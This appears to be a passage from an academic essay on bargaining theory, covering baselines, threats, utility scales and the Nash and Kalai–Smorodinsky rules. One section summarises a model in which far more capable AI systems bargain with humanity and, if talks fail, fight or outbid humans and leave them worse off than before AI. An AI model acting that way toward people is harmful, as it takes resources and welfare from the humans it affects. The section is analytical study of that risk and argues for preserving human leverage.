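Diffractor first suggested replacing threats with a fallback from which neither party would want to deviate alone. If the talks fail, each party then does what it said it would do. One commenter objected that this begs the question in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver may do best by committing to go straight if bargaining breaks down, so going straight isn't an absurd fallback. There can also be many fallbacks from which neither party would want to deviate alone, as with the roommates.

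Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), works as follows for two parties who can pay each other:

1. One party goes first and commits to an action. It expects a selfish response, but can pay the other party to choose whichever response maximises their total. The payment only has to match what the selfish response would have earned.
2. The party going first chooses the action that leaves it with the most after this payment.
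3. The other party offers it exactly that amount to join the plan with the highest total overall, and keeps the rest.
4. The ROSE value is the average over the two possible orders.

If Cara goes first, she takes the beach. Dan could earn $100 beside her, so she adds $20 to the $80 he earns at the airport and keeps $580. If Dan goes first, he takes the beach. Cara could earn $300 beside him, so he would have to add $60 to the $240 she earns at the airport, leaving him $140. Cara therefore pays him $60 to take the airport instead, which brings his total there to $140, and she keeps $540. On average, Cara gets $560 and Dan gets $120.

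The rumour no longer helps Dan, because it would cut Cara's earnings by $200 at the airport as well as at the beach, and he would still have to pay her $60 to leave. But a rumour that hurts Cara only at the beach does help him, because she would then leave for the airport without payment, which raises his average to $150. This second rumour would gain him $80 under the CoCo value, so the ROSE value reduces the reward for this conditional threat without removing it.

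To get this result, Diffractor gives up monotonicity in strategies. A new option never hurts the party going first, but it can lower a party's average. With three or more parties, Diffractor must also give up the assumption that a group is worth what it would get as a single player against everyone else. Diffractor has a simple proof that only the ROSE value meets a set of plausible axioms, but the proof covers only cases in which one side can do nothing except pay. If the parties can't pay each other, the ROSE method can select several outcomes, and the parties still have to bargain over which one to choose.

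An error theorist can support the ROSE value without claiming that threats are wrong. People who expect to deal with many others may want a policy that doesn't encourage those others to develop threats. This argument is weaker for Dan, who already has his rumour. The ROSE value also doesn't especially favour the weaker party. Even without any rumour, Dan gets half as much under it as under the CoCo value.

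### Baselines that exclude force

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, says that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He is criticizing the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who in 1955 used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians, Matthew and Luke. Matthew plays the trumpet and would rather they both play at once than neither play. Luke plays the piano and prefers silence to the noise. This gives Matthew a threat advantage, so Braithwaite allots him 26 evenings and Luke 17. Rawls adds that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same analysis would let Matthew play whenever he liked. According to Rawls, the analysis lacks a status quo that is acceptable "from a moral point of view".

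Rawls therefore has people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. In his later work, he measures mutual advantage from an equal division rather than from existing holdings, because those holdings partly reflect luck and past injustice (Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*).

Rawls's objection can't persuade an error theorist as it stands, since error theorists don't think any settlement is just. But Rawls also writes that people accept principles of justice to avoid appealing to force and cunning. This gives Luke a reason to reject Braithwaite's division. It gives Matthew a reason only if he would lose by fighting, and even then he can avoid the fight by agreeing to terms that reflect his advantage. If Matthew would refuse a deal that ignored his advantage, an arbitrator who wants both men to agree may have to take that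 advantage into account.

*Justice as Optimific Bargaining* (Studtmann, 2025) tries to answer Rawls within Nash's framework by applying a moral rule that combines Kantian duties with utilitarian concern for others. Parties who follow this rule choose "maximal disagreement points" and treat them as rights, which equalises their bargaining power. This may work as a defence of Nash bargaining against Rawls, but it adds the moral premise that Rawls said was missing. Unless Matthew accepts the rule, he has no reason to grant Luke these rights.

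Studtmann then divides the surplus using a "Kantian solution" that satisfies symmetry, Pareto optimality, scale invariance, strong monotonicity and contraction consistency (another name for independence of irrelevant alternatives). No rule that always picks a feasible outcome can satisfy all five, because by Nash's theorem it would have to be the Nash rule, which violates strong monotonicity. The theorem doesn't apply to Studtmann's solution because the solution sometimes picks outcomes that the parties can't reach. Studtmann therefore presents it as an ideal for them to approach.

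A guaranteed minimum is a more modest way to protect the weaker party. Otsuka discusses a principle that maximises average income and wealth subject to a floor for the least advantaged, which Rawls regarded as the strongest rival to his own. But a floor on the final settlement is different from a minimum that a party receives even if the talks fail. The Nash rule still gives Ben a third of the pie if an arbitrator only requires that he end up with at least a fifth, but it gives him five ninths if he gets that fifth even without an agreement.

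Whether a guaranteed minimum needs a moral premise depends on where it comes from. If the law already promises Ben a fifth of the pie, the arbitrator can treat that as an ordinary fact about what happens without a deal. If there is no such law, Ann might still support a minimum as insurance, but only if she thinks she could one day be in Ben's position.

Gauthier's proviso forbids people to better their own situation by worsening someone else's, compared with how that person would have fared without them. The baseline excludes whatever people gained by breaking this rule. Gauthier argued that rationality supports the proviso. In one of his stories, slave owners tire of the cost of coercion and free their slaves in return for continued service. Both sides seem to gain, but once freed, the slaves have no reason to keep serving. People who keep agreements of this sort also invite others to coerce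 them.

This is a good argument against relying on a deal after the coercion has ended. It is much weaker if the owners can easily bring back the whips, because the former slaves then have a reason to keep serving. To condemn that deal too, Gauthier would need to add a moral premise or show that people who refuse such deals do better in the long run.

Using how each person would fare alone as the baseline can also be impractical. If Dan didn't exist, Cara would have the beach to herself and earn $600. Without Cara, Dan would earn $200 there. These amounts add up to $800, but Cara and Dan can earn at most $680 together. Every agreement would therefore leave at least one vendor below the baseline, so the bargaining problem would have no solution.

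### A model with two baselines

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models bargaining between humanity and a far more capable population of AI systems. The difference between having no contact and having no agreement is central to the paper. The two sides divide one unit of resources. Before AI, humans have all of it and get a payoff of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI then makes resources s times as productive in human hands, so a share x gives humans 1 − e^(−sx). To be as well off as before, humans need a share of 1/s, which is a quarter of the resources if they become four times as productive.

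Mohseni calls humans' pre-AI payoff the no-interaction baseline. If bargaining fails, humans lose a fraction δ of that payoff, perhaps because the AI fights them or outbids them for land, energy and materials. The agreement is a Nash solution weighted by bargaining power, and it guarantees humans only what they would get if bargaining failed. They can therefore sign a peaceful, efficient deal that is better for them than no deal but leaves them worse off than if AI had never existed.

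If the AI doesn't care about humans and they can't harm it, it will give up at most the fraction of its output that depends on their help. If it could produce 80 per cent of its output alone, it would leave them at most a fifth of the resources, less than the quarter they need. Even an AI that depended on humans completely could push them below their pre-AI payoff if it had enough bargaining power. It would only have to give them enough to keep them working, or what they would get if bargaining failed, whichever was greater.

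In this model, threats can also protect the weaker side. If humans can impose costs on the AI that are large relative to its output, they can demand more, and Mohseni recommends preserving this ability. A rule that excluded all threats from the baseline would remove this leverage along with the AI's threats against humans, so whether humans would gain depends on which side's threats are stronger.

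These results assume that as AI becomes more capable, it depends less on humans and can do them more harm if bargaining fails. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from humans, δ is zero and humans keep their pre-AI payoff. Mohseni uses that payoff as a benchmark because people who hope for a mutually beneficial relationship with AI expect to be better off with it than without it. Mohseni doesn't claim that it is the right standard for judging the outcome.

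### Counting gains or sacrifices

An arbitrator who has settled on a baseline still has to decide whether to measure outcomes from it. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, describes a negotiation between Nalebuff's company and one 2,000 times its size, which could buy ingredients cheaply enough to save $5 million. The larger company asked for 80 per cent of the savings. Money mattered less to it, so it would need $4 million to gain as much as the smaller company would from $1 million. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up the $4 million. Each side wanted to equalise something, but the larger company measured gains from having no deal, while the smaller one measured sacrifices from getting everything. (In the end, the larger company bought the smaller one.)

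If the frontier of possible utilities is a straight line, Nash's rule would give each side half of the utility it could get from the whole $5 million, on either framing. Nalebuff uses a serving of broccoli to show what can happen when the frontier isn't straight. Bea wants the whole serving, but Abe wants only two thirds of it. Both get nothing without a deal, and each gets a utility of 1 from having as much as they want. If Bea receives a share b, her utility is b and Abe's is 1.5(1 − b), up to his maximum of 1. The product of their utilities is largest at b = 1/2, so the Nash solution gives each half the serving.

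Nalebuff applies Nash's axioms to each person's sacrifice, which is how far they fall short of their ideal. Scale invariance lets us measure these sacrifices in servings. If Abe gets a share a, he gives up 2/3 − a and Bea gives up a, so their sacrifices always add up to 2/3. Nalebuff adds hypothetical options that are bad for Abe until the set of possible sacrifices is symmetrical. Symmetry and Pareto optimality then require each person to give up a third of a serving. By independence, removing the added options doesn't change the answer. Abe therefore gets a third of the serving rather than half, even though the people, the broccoli and the axioms are the same.

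A defender of Nash could reply that gains deserve priority because either person can bring about the baseline by walking out, whereas they can't both have their ideal. Nalebuff acknowledges this difference. But being able to walk out only explains why nobody accepts less than their baseline, and both divisions leave Abe and Bea well above it. Experiments don't clearly favour either framing. Nalebuff reports that people dividing tokens of unequal value in a 1974 study came closer to equal sacrifices, while most pairs in a game from a 1979 study came close to equal gains.

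Nalebuff's repair is to apply the independence axiom only when the larger and smaller sets have the same ideal point and neither contains anything worse than the baseline. The first condition rules out the derivation of the even split, which compares Abe with an imaginary Abe who wants the whole serving and so in effect gives him credit for giving up broccoli he never wanted. The second rules out the derivation of the split by sacrifices, which adds options that Abe would never accept because they would leave him worse off than having no deal.

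With this limited axiom, the other Nash axioms and a continuity condition, the solution must lie between the Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian outcomes. Here, Abe must get between 0.4 and 0.667 of the serving, so he can no longer get one third, as he did under equal sacrifices.

The rules at the two ends of this range, Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarianism, each give the same result whether the problem is framed in terms of gains or sacrifices. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each person 60 per cent of what they want, so each sacrifices 40 per cent. Relative utilitarianism gives Abe all that he wants, which maximises the sum of their gains and minimises the sum of their sacrifices. Nalebuff derives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule by adding a reciprocity axiom, and relative utilitarianism by modifying symmetry to allow ties. Invariance to framing removes an artefact without any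 moral premise, but it gives Abe and Bea no reason to prefer one of these rules to the other.

Without side payments, the ROSE method also measures sacrifices. It selects an outcome where both parties' sacrifices are equal after we convert one party's utility into the other's, using the rate at which the two utilities trade off at that outcome. For the broccoli, this gives Abe a third. For the pie, it gives Ann 0.556 if neither she nor Ben gets anything without a deal. Her share stays at 0.556 when Ben can hurt her, because his threat doesn't change the best that either of them could hope for. It rises to 0.689 when Ann can take 0.3 of the pie alone, because Ben can then no longer hope for the whole pie. A method that measures from the ideal point therefore still needs a baseline, because the baseline limits what each party can ask for.

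## Choosing a scale for each party's preferences

The baseline gives an arbitrator a natural zero for each party's utility, but not a unit. If we double Ben's numbers, he still accepts and refuses the same gambles, so we can't work out from his choices or Ann's how many of her units equal one of his.

### Doubling Ben's numbers

The table gives Ann's share for three ways of writing Ben's utility, all of which represent the same preferences.

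| Solution | Ben's utility is ½√(1 − x) | √(1 − x) | 2√(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.390 | 0.618 | 0.828 |
| Utilitarian | 0.938 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When Ben's numbers double, the egalitarian rule has to give Ann more pie to keep her number as high as his. The utilitarian rule instead gives Ben the whole pie, because giving him any slice now adds at least as much to the total as giving it to Ann. Ben would want to exaggerate his numbers under the utilitarian rule and understate them under the egalitarian one.

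The best argument for scale invariance as an escape from arbitrariness is that it stops the choice of units from affecting the outcome, without any moral premise. Under the utilitarian rule, changing the units cuts Ann's share of the pie from three quarters to nothing, much as it gave the Union everything in the tariff dispute. The other three rules give the same division whatever the units.

Engineers run into the same problem when they automate resource sharing. Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, consider electric cars charging from a limited supply. Many allocations are stable, meaning that no driver can do better by changing only their own charging. Engineers usually pick the one in which all drivers face the same implicit price for the shared capacity, and they often defend it as fair. Hall and colleagues show that changing the units of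 a driver's costs doesn't affect which allocations are stable, but can change which one this method picks. If a driver's costs are multiplied by three, each increase in those costs counts three times as much. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the factor of three reflects an accurately measured need.

### When the unit means something

Sometimes the units aren't arbitrary. If Ann's and Ben's utilities are the amounts they would pay for their shares, both are measured in dollars. Peitler accepts that scale invariance is inappropriate in such cases. If we drop scale invariance from the axioms for relative utilitarianism and impose Nash's independence axiom at full strength, we get the ordinary utilitarian rule.

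If the parties can pay each other, maximising the total needs no moral defence because it is just Pareto optimality, as when Cara paid Dan to move to the airport. But if no money changes hands, the rule favours whoever would pay more, and that may be whoever is richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* (2006) similarly objects that policy tests are typically biased towards the rich if they require only that the winners could compensate the losers.

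Scale invariance also means something different here. Rachmilevitch points out that when utilities measure willingness to pay, scale invariance and Pareto optimality together make Ann's share independent of how intensely Ben wants the pie. This is more than a remark about notation, and Rachmilevitch describes it as a possible "principle of justice". In another of Rachmilevitch's interpretations, the parties may lose their shares after they have settled. If Ben has a 50 per cent chance of dropping his pie on the way home, the expected utility of every share he could get is halved. A scale-invariant rule leaves his share unchanged. The egalitarian rule raises it from 38 to 61 per cent to compensate him, and the utilitarian rule cuts it from 25 to 6 per cent because pie given to him now produces less expected utility. An arbitrator who wants to ignore the halving needs a reason other than that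 it is meaningless.

An error theorist can accept that people's enjoyment can be compared. It may be a psychological fact that Ann enjoys pie more than Ben does. Mariotti quotes Jon Elster and John Roemer, who compare such facts to whether it was raining when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, a question that has an answer even if we can never find it. But the error theorist denies that the answer would by itself give Ben a reason to hand over any pie. So the strongest error-theoretic argument for scale invariance is that a selfish party has no reason to care how intense the other's preferences are, even if those intensities are real.

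### The exchange rate inside the Nash solution

The Nash rule ignores whatever units we choose, but it may still compare the parties implicitly. As John Harsanyi first showed in 1959, there are units in which the egalitarian and utilitarian rules both pick the Nash point too. (The proof of Nash's theorem uses the same ones.)

For Ann and Ben, these units make one of Ben's original units worth about 1.15 of Ann's, so a utilitarian who accepted that exchange rate would choose the Nash division. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, makes the existence of such units a condition for accepting an outcome. On Shapley's view, bargaining makes people's utilities comparable because they have to decide both what they want and "how badly they want" it. The published version describes these comparisons as "implicit in the solution".

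I doubt that these implied exchange rates compare how much Ann and Ben enjoy pie. If Ann can take 0.3 of the pie without Ben's consent, the implied value of Ben's unit falls from 1.15 to 0.97 of Ann's. If Ben is instead guaranteed 0.2, it rises to 1.49. The rate changes in both cases even though neither of them likes pie any more or less than before. We also have to find the Nash outcome before we can calculate the rate, so the rate can't be our reason for choosing that outcome.

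The Nash rule equalises the parties' willingness to risk the deal. At the Nash division, Ann and Ben would each accept a risk of about 1.5 per cent of losing everything for another hundredth of the pie. At an even split, she would accept 2 per cent and he would accept only 1. Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz called this quantity "boldness" in 1977. Because probabilities mean the same for everyone, an arbitrator can compare the parties' boldness without putting their utilities on a common scale. A forecaster may have good reason to compare boldness, since the bolder party can hold out for more, but an arbitrator still has to explain why the bolder party should get more when nobody is holding out.

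### Guarantees that hold on any scale

Mariotti's arbitrator, who thinks there is a right scale but doesn't know what it is, could also try to promise each party at least the smaller of what the utilitarian and egalitarian rules would give them on that scale. If Ben complained, the arbitrator could reply that at least one of these two respectable rules would have given him no more.

Rachmilevitch reports that, for two parties, the Nash rule is the only scale-invariant rule that keeps this promise, if small changes in the problem must lead only to small changes in the outcome. We can see why from Harsanyi's units. If those are right, both benchmark rules give Ann exactly two thirds, so any rule that keeps the promise must do the same. Scale invariance then requires the rule to give her two thirds in all other units too.

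The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has a parallel result, in which the promise uses the equal-loss rule instead of the utilitarian rule. Under the equal-loss rule, both parties fall short of their ideals by the same amount. When the parties' ideal gains are equal, the equal-gain and equal-loss outcomes are both the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. Rachmilevitch then combines all three benchmarks. A continuous, scale-invariant rule keeps the combined promise if and only if it never gives either party less than the smaller of that party's Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs. In the pie example, Ann therefore gets between 0.618 and 0.667.

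That range is narrow for an arbitrator who knows nothing about the right scale. But the range depends on which rules count as benchmarks, and Ben may not care that a rule he never accepted would have treated him worse.

The approach also fails with more than two parties. The equal-loss rule may then have no outcome to pick, and Rachmilevitch reports that no scale-invariant rule keeps even the promise based on the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Suppose three people can choose among agreements worth (48, 12, 12), (72, 15, 3) and (16, 16, 16) to them, or any lottery over these, and get nothing if they don't agree. The Nash rule picks the first agreement, which has the largest product, and gives the second person 12. The utilitarian rule would pick the second agreement and give that person 15, and the egalitarian rule would pick the third and give them 16.

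### Paying for a dislike of risk

Under a scale-invariant rule, changing the unit of Ben's utility doesn't affect his share, but his attitude to gambling still does. Suppose his utility is the fourth root of his share instead of the square root. He would now accept as little as a sixteenth of the pie in place of a coin toss for all of it. Ann's Nash share rises to 0.8, the x that maximises x(1 − x)^¼. Her share also rises under the other scale-invariant rules, from 0.618 to 0.724 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and from 0.75 to 0.843 under relative utilitarianism.

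This is hard to defend at first sight, because the settlement divides the pie without any gamble, and Ben may enjoy his share as much as anyone. It makes sense as a forecast of how the two would haggle, since Ben is terrified that the talks will fail and Ann can exploit that, but the arbitrator was supposed to spare them the haggling.

A better defence compares an even split with a coin toss for the whole pie, which would treat Ann and Ben alike and require no measurement of anything. Ann values half the pie for certain exactly as much as the toss, while Ben much prefers the certain half. An even split therefore gives Ben the entire benefit of avoiding the gamble, and Ann can reasonably ask for some of that benefit. Any split that gives her between a half and fifteen sixteenths of the pie is at least as good as the toss for both of them.

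Rachmilevitch cites a 2007 theorem by Geoffroy de Clippel that builds on this idea. It shows that the Nash rule is the only two-party rule that meets two conditions. The rule must always give each party at least as much as a coin toss between their ideal outcomes would, and the settlement must stay the same when the baseline moves part of the way towards it. (The baseline might move like this if the parties thought they had some chance of reaching the same settlement after the talks failed.) Neither condition involves units, so someone could arrive at the Nash rule without assuming scale invariance.

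I find this defence partly persuasive, but Ben can reply that nobody was going to toss a coin. If the talks fail, they both get nothing. The defence also treats all dislike of risk alike. Ben might be timid, or he might be hungry and need to go home with something. If both lead to the same choices among gambles, the model treats them the same, and a hungry Ben gets less because of his hunger.

### What the utilities leave out

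The economist John Roemer made a general version of this complaint against the welfarism of bargaining theory in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a prize that only one of two people can have. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both recommend a fair coin toss, whether the prize is one dollar for either winner or one dollar for the first person and ten for the second.

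Roemer's article also includes a theorem, aimed at people who want to equalise resources rather than welfare, that any rule meeting a certain list of conditions must equalise welfare anyway. Roemer concluded that a theory of justice has to consider the "names" of goods, meaning which goods they are, and not just the utility they produce. He didn't conclude that we should equalise welfare.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon agreed with this conclusion and with Roemer's criticisms of bargaining theory, but in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986) he argues that the theorem assumes what it is meant to prove. One of its conditions is that nobody's utility falls when there are more resources to share. Someone who cares about resources would require only that nobody's bundle get smaller.

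Another condition concerns consistency between problems. Roemer motivates it with the example of Andrea and Bob, who get different amounts of utility from corn because their endorphin levels differ. If endorphins are a hidden resource, an equal division of resources should take them into account. Scanlon replies that the condition applies whenever the utilities have the right pattern, whatever causes it. It would also cover people who enjoy certain crackers only with certain cheeses, though no hidden resource is involved. The natural reason to accept such a broad condition is that only utility matters. Chen and Maskin (1999) support Scanlon's suspicion in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, noting that the condition implies welfarism on the problems Roemer considers.

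Scanlon would measure shares by how well they serve interests that people have in common, such as food, shelter and education. In a society with several religions, everyone has an interest in being free to practise their own. Scanlon thinks people who have that freedom are not owed compensation for any guilt their religion makes them feel, though a welfarist might have to offer it.

An arbitrator could use such a list without claiming it is morally correct, as long as the parties recognise the interests on it as their own. But Scanlon accepts that any list has to be argued for. If Ben says hunger should count and Ann says it shouldn't, the list won't settle their dispute.

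A later result shows that Nash's theorem depends heavily on welfarism. *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990) restates Nash's axioms for rules that can consider the options themselves as well as their utilities. For any finite number of disputes, and any choice of a Pareto-optimal lottery in each, some rule satisfies all the axioms and makes exactly those choices, as long as the choices don't directly contradict an axiom. So although the axioms seemed to leave the arbitrator no discretion, they leave almost complete discretion without welfarism.

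### Rebuilding the Nash rule without welfarism

De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, agrees that welfarism is unattractive as a starting point. In one example, two risk-neutral people can share up to $4. In another, a risk-averse person could get up to $16 and a risk-neutral one up to $4. In a third, two people with different tastes divide four apples and four bananas. All three disputes have the same feasible set of utilities, so they all count as symmetrical under Nash's symmetry axiom. In the first, each person gets $2. In the second, the risk-averse person gets $4 and the risk-neutral one gets $2. In the third, each person gets two apples and two bananas. Only the first dispute looks symmetrical before we translate it into utilities.

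But de Clippel shows that a much weaker assumption can take welfarism's place. It is that the settlement shouldn't depend on the parties' preferences about options that aren't available. Together with versions of Nash's axioms for goods and lotteries, and a few technical conditions, this again singles out the Nash rule. For Ann and the original Ben, with his square-root utility, the argument goes like this:

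1. Imagine a pie a third larger than the real one, which nobody can cut. Ann and Ben differ only in their attitudes to smaller pieces, and there are none. The rule must therefore treat them alike and toss a fair coin.
2. Ann likes this toss exactly as much as two thirds of the real pie. Ben likes it exactly as much as one third of the real pie.
3. Now allow them either to award the large pie or to cut the real one. For every cut, some lottery over the large pie is at least as good for both of them. By Pareto optimality and independence, the rule must still pick the fair toss, or something that both of them like equally well. Giving Ann two thirds of the real pie qualifies.
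4. Take the large pie away. By independence, Ann still gets two thirds.

This argument uses no utility numbers or comparisons between people. It is probably the best reply to the objection that the Nash rule depends on an arbitrary way of describing the parties.

Someone who prefers an even split can still object at the first step. One alternative rule takes the guaranteed amount of pie that each person would accept in place of their prospects, and makes the smaller amount as large as possible. It gives Ann and Ben half each whenever they can cut the pie, and it satisfies de Clippel's other axioms. If they can't cut the pie, it gives Ben a 62 per cent chance of getting it, because a chance of pie is worth less guaranteed pie to him than to Ann. The new assumption rules this out. So whether Ben's dislike of risk leaves him with less pie depends on whether it may give him better odds when the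 pie can't be cut.

### Dividing goods instead of utilities

The Nash rule still requires preferences among gambles. In some disputes, an arbitrator knows only how each party ranks the possible bundles of goods. Any numbers that increase with the ranking then represent it equally well, and scale invariance is no longer enough to make the outcome independent of which numbers the arbitrator chooses.

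Alon and Lehrer (2016), in *Competitive equilibrium as a bargaining solution*, show how the choice of utility scale can change the outcome, using two business partners dividing an acre of land. We could represent each partner's utility by the fraction of the land they get, or by √x for the first partner and 1 − √(1 − x) for the second, where x is that partner's own fraction. Both choices give the same triangle of feasible utilities, and all the well-known bargaining rules pick its midpoint. If utility is the fraction of land, each partner gets half an acre. With the square-root utilities, the first partner gets a quarter of an acre and the second gets three quarters.

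No rule that works only with utilities can sensibly avoid this. Since the triangle is the same, the rule must pick the same pair of utilities both times. To be unaffected by the change of description, it must also pick the same division of the land. But a share of x gives the first partner a utility of x on one description and √x on the other, and these are equal only if x is 0 or 1, so the rule would have to give one partner everything or leave both with nothing. De Clippel credits the general version of this result to Shapley.

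Alon and Lehrer therefore define their solution on the goods themselves. Each party starts with what they would get without an agreement, plus an equal share of whatever is left. They then trade at market prices until nobody wants to trade further. With only one good there is nothing to trade, so Ann and Ben get half the pie each, however much Ben dislikes risk. If Ann would get 0.3 of the pie without an agreement, she gets that plus half the rest, or 0.65, while the Nash rule would give her 0.767.

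This solution can also account for ownership. Suppose two partners need both land and seed, and each good is useless without the other. If the talks fail, the first partner keeps all the land and the second gets nothing. Both would then have zero utility, so a rule that uses only utilities treats them as equals. Alon and Lehrer's method starts the first partner with all the land and half the seed. If both partners value the two goods equally, the first ends up with three quarters of each.

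The method relies on market prices that balance supply and demand, but such prices may not exist, or there may be several sets of them. Other rules based on rankings give different answers. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed choosing a Pareto-optimal division in which everyone likes their own bundle exactly as much as a common reference bundle. With three or more people, this rule may give one person more of every good than another. That can't happen under Alon and Lehrer's rule when nobody owns anything beforehand.

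Dividing goods instead of utilities doesn't always lead to equal shares, either. Chen and Maskin study people who bargain over inputs that each will use in private production. They require Pareto optimality, equal utility for identical parties, and that nobody lose when technology improves. Equal shares meet all three conditions for a pie like Ann and Ben's. But if production has increasing returns, a gamble for all the inputs may be better for both parties than half each. When the conditions must cover such cases too, only the egalitarian rule satisfies them, so the result again depends on the units chosen for each person's utility. Chen and Maskin suggest giving each person a utility of 1 for the best outcome they could have under any conceivable technology. The arbitrator then doesn't have to judge who is better off, but does need a reason to treat those best outcomes as equal.

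Alon and Lehrer also have to justify equal shares. They hope that business partners will agree to the method in their contract, before the partners know what they will disagree about. But Ann is already in a dispute, and she would get two thirds of the pie under the Nash rule and only half under Alon and Lehrer's method.

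## Choosing between independence and monotonicity

Suppose Ann and Ben agree that their utilities should determine how a pie is divided, and that the units of utility are irrelevant. They still have to choose between the Nash rule, which gives Ann 0.667 of the pie, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives her 0.618. The rules differ in whether they satisfy independence or individual monotonicity. Rachmilevitch points out in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that no rule satisfying Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance can satisfy both.

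### Where each axiom enters Nash's proof

For Ann and Ben, Nash's proof uses scale invariance to rescale their utilities so that the division with the largest product of utilities gives each of them 1. Every possible division then lies within the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the whole triangle were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require the rule to pick (1, 1). Independence requires the rule to still pick (1, 1) when we remove the points that the real pie can't provide.

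Pareto optimality matters less here than it seems to. Roth notes in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* that we could replace it with the requirement that every party get more than its baseline.

The step that uses independence is the controversial one. In the original units, Ann could get up to 1.333 in the triangle and Ben up to 1.155, and the point that is (1, 1) in the rescaled units gives each of them half of their maximum. Deleting the imaginary options cuts Ann's maximum by 25 per cent and Ben's by only 13 per cent. Someone who thinks a settlement should reflect what each party could hope for would expect Ann to lose ground, but independence implies that she loses nothing.

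### Ruling out bargains nobody would choose

Nash defends independence by appealing to consent. If two people would settle on a certain bargain, they should also accept an agreement "of lesser restrictiveness" that rules out only some of the other options. That agreement leaves them with the smaller bargaining problem.

This is convincing if the two people have already settled. Suppose Ann has a signed agreement for two thirds of the pie, and Ben proposes to rule out every division that would give her more. She loses nothing by agreeing. But if they are still negotiating, she would be foolish to agree, because two thirds would become the most she could hope for while Ben could still hope for everything. The Nash rule would still give her two thirds, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would now give her only 0.481. *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare* (Lensberg 1985) describes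 this common objection to independence: narrowing the options may weaken someone's bargaining position, and the axiom rules out any response to that.

Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, prove that a rule satisfies independence if and only if it always picks the outcome that ranks above every available rival in a fixed set of pairwise rankings. The two parties then choose as though they were one person with fixed preferences, and Nash's defence may be assuming that they should. Independence is very plausible for one person. If you would order fish from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, learning that the chicken has run out gives you no reason to order steak instead. But Ann and Ben want different things, and it isn't clear why their joint choices should be consistent in this way.

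The pairwise rankings can also form a cycle. Peters and Wakker construct a Pareto-optimal rule that satisfies independence but ranks (9, 1) above (4, 8), (4, 8) above (8, 4), (8, 4) above (1, 9), and (1, 9) above (9, 1). A continuity condition rules out such cycles for two parties, but not for three or more.

### Losing from better options

Kalai and Smorodinsky object that under the Nash rule a party can lose when its options improve. Suppose two parties can reach (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7), (1, 0) or any lottery over these, and get nothing if they don't agree. The Nash rule picks (0.7, 0.7). *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger 2017) shows that if the option (0.8, 0.65) is added, the Nash outcome moves there. The product of the utilities rises because the first party gains 14 per cent and the second loses only 7 per cent. Yet the second party's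 options have improved, since for any given utility of the first party, the second can now get at least as much as before.

Individual monotonicity rules this out because the first party's best possible utility hasn't changed. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the outcome stays at (0.7, 0.7), since each party's best possible utility is 1 both before and after the change.

Individual monotonicity does not protect a bargainer from losing when the other's ideal rises. Suppose a baker raises Ann's ideal by offering her a pie one and a half times as large as the original, on condition that Ben consents and gets none of it. The Nash rule then recommends a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of taking the offer and a 75 per cent chance of splitting the original pie equally. Ben's utility falls from 0.577 to 0.530. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the chance of taking the offer is 27 per cent and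 Ben's utility falls from 0.618 to 0.515. He loses about twice as much under this rule, although Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed it to prevent losses from better options.

If the baker's pie is only a fifth larger than the original, the Nash outcome doesn't change, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises Ann's share of the original pie from 0.618 to 0.679, even though the offer has no chance of being used. Ann therefore has a reason to collect extravagant offers that she will never use.

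Monotonicity also conflicts with Pareto optimality and symmetry when there are three or more parties. Roth concludes that no rule then satisfies all three, even if monotonicity is weakened to apply only when the ideal point doesn't move. In his example, three people can reach (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) or a lottery over the two, so any Pareto-optimal rule must give the third person 1. Adding every outcome in which nobody gets more than 1 and the total is at most 2 leaves everyone's ideal at 1 but makes the problem symmetrical, so symmetry and Pareto optimality now give each person two thirds. The third person loses a third of their utility because the group has more options.

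Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) avoids this problem by restricting monotonicity further and adding a version of independence that applies only when the ideal point stays fixed. The resulting rule maximizes the smallest fraction of their ideal gain that anyone receives, then the next smallest, and so on. So someone who prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky approach because they distrust independence has to accept a limited form of it to get this extension.

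### Looking for a fact that decides

Ann's and Ben's preferences don't settle which axiom to use. If each looks only at this pie, Ann will favour independence because it gets her 0.667, and Ben will favour monotonicity because it gets him 0.382 instead of 0.333. Mariotti thinks independence is a reasonable condition on an individual's choices but finds it hard to see as a compelling requirement for a fair arbitrator. An error theorist faces the slightly different difficulty that Ben's own choices can be consistent even if he rejects a rule that would make the pair's choices consistent, so in rejecting it he isn't making a mistake about what he wants.

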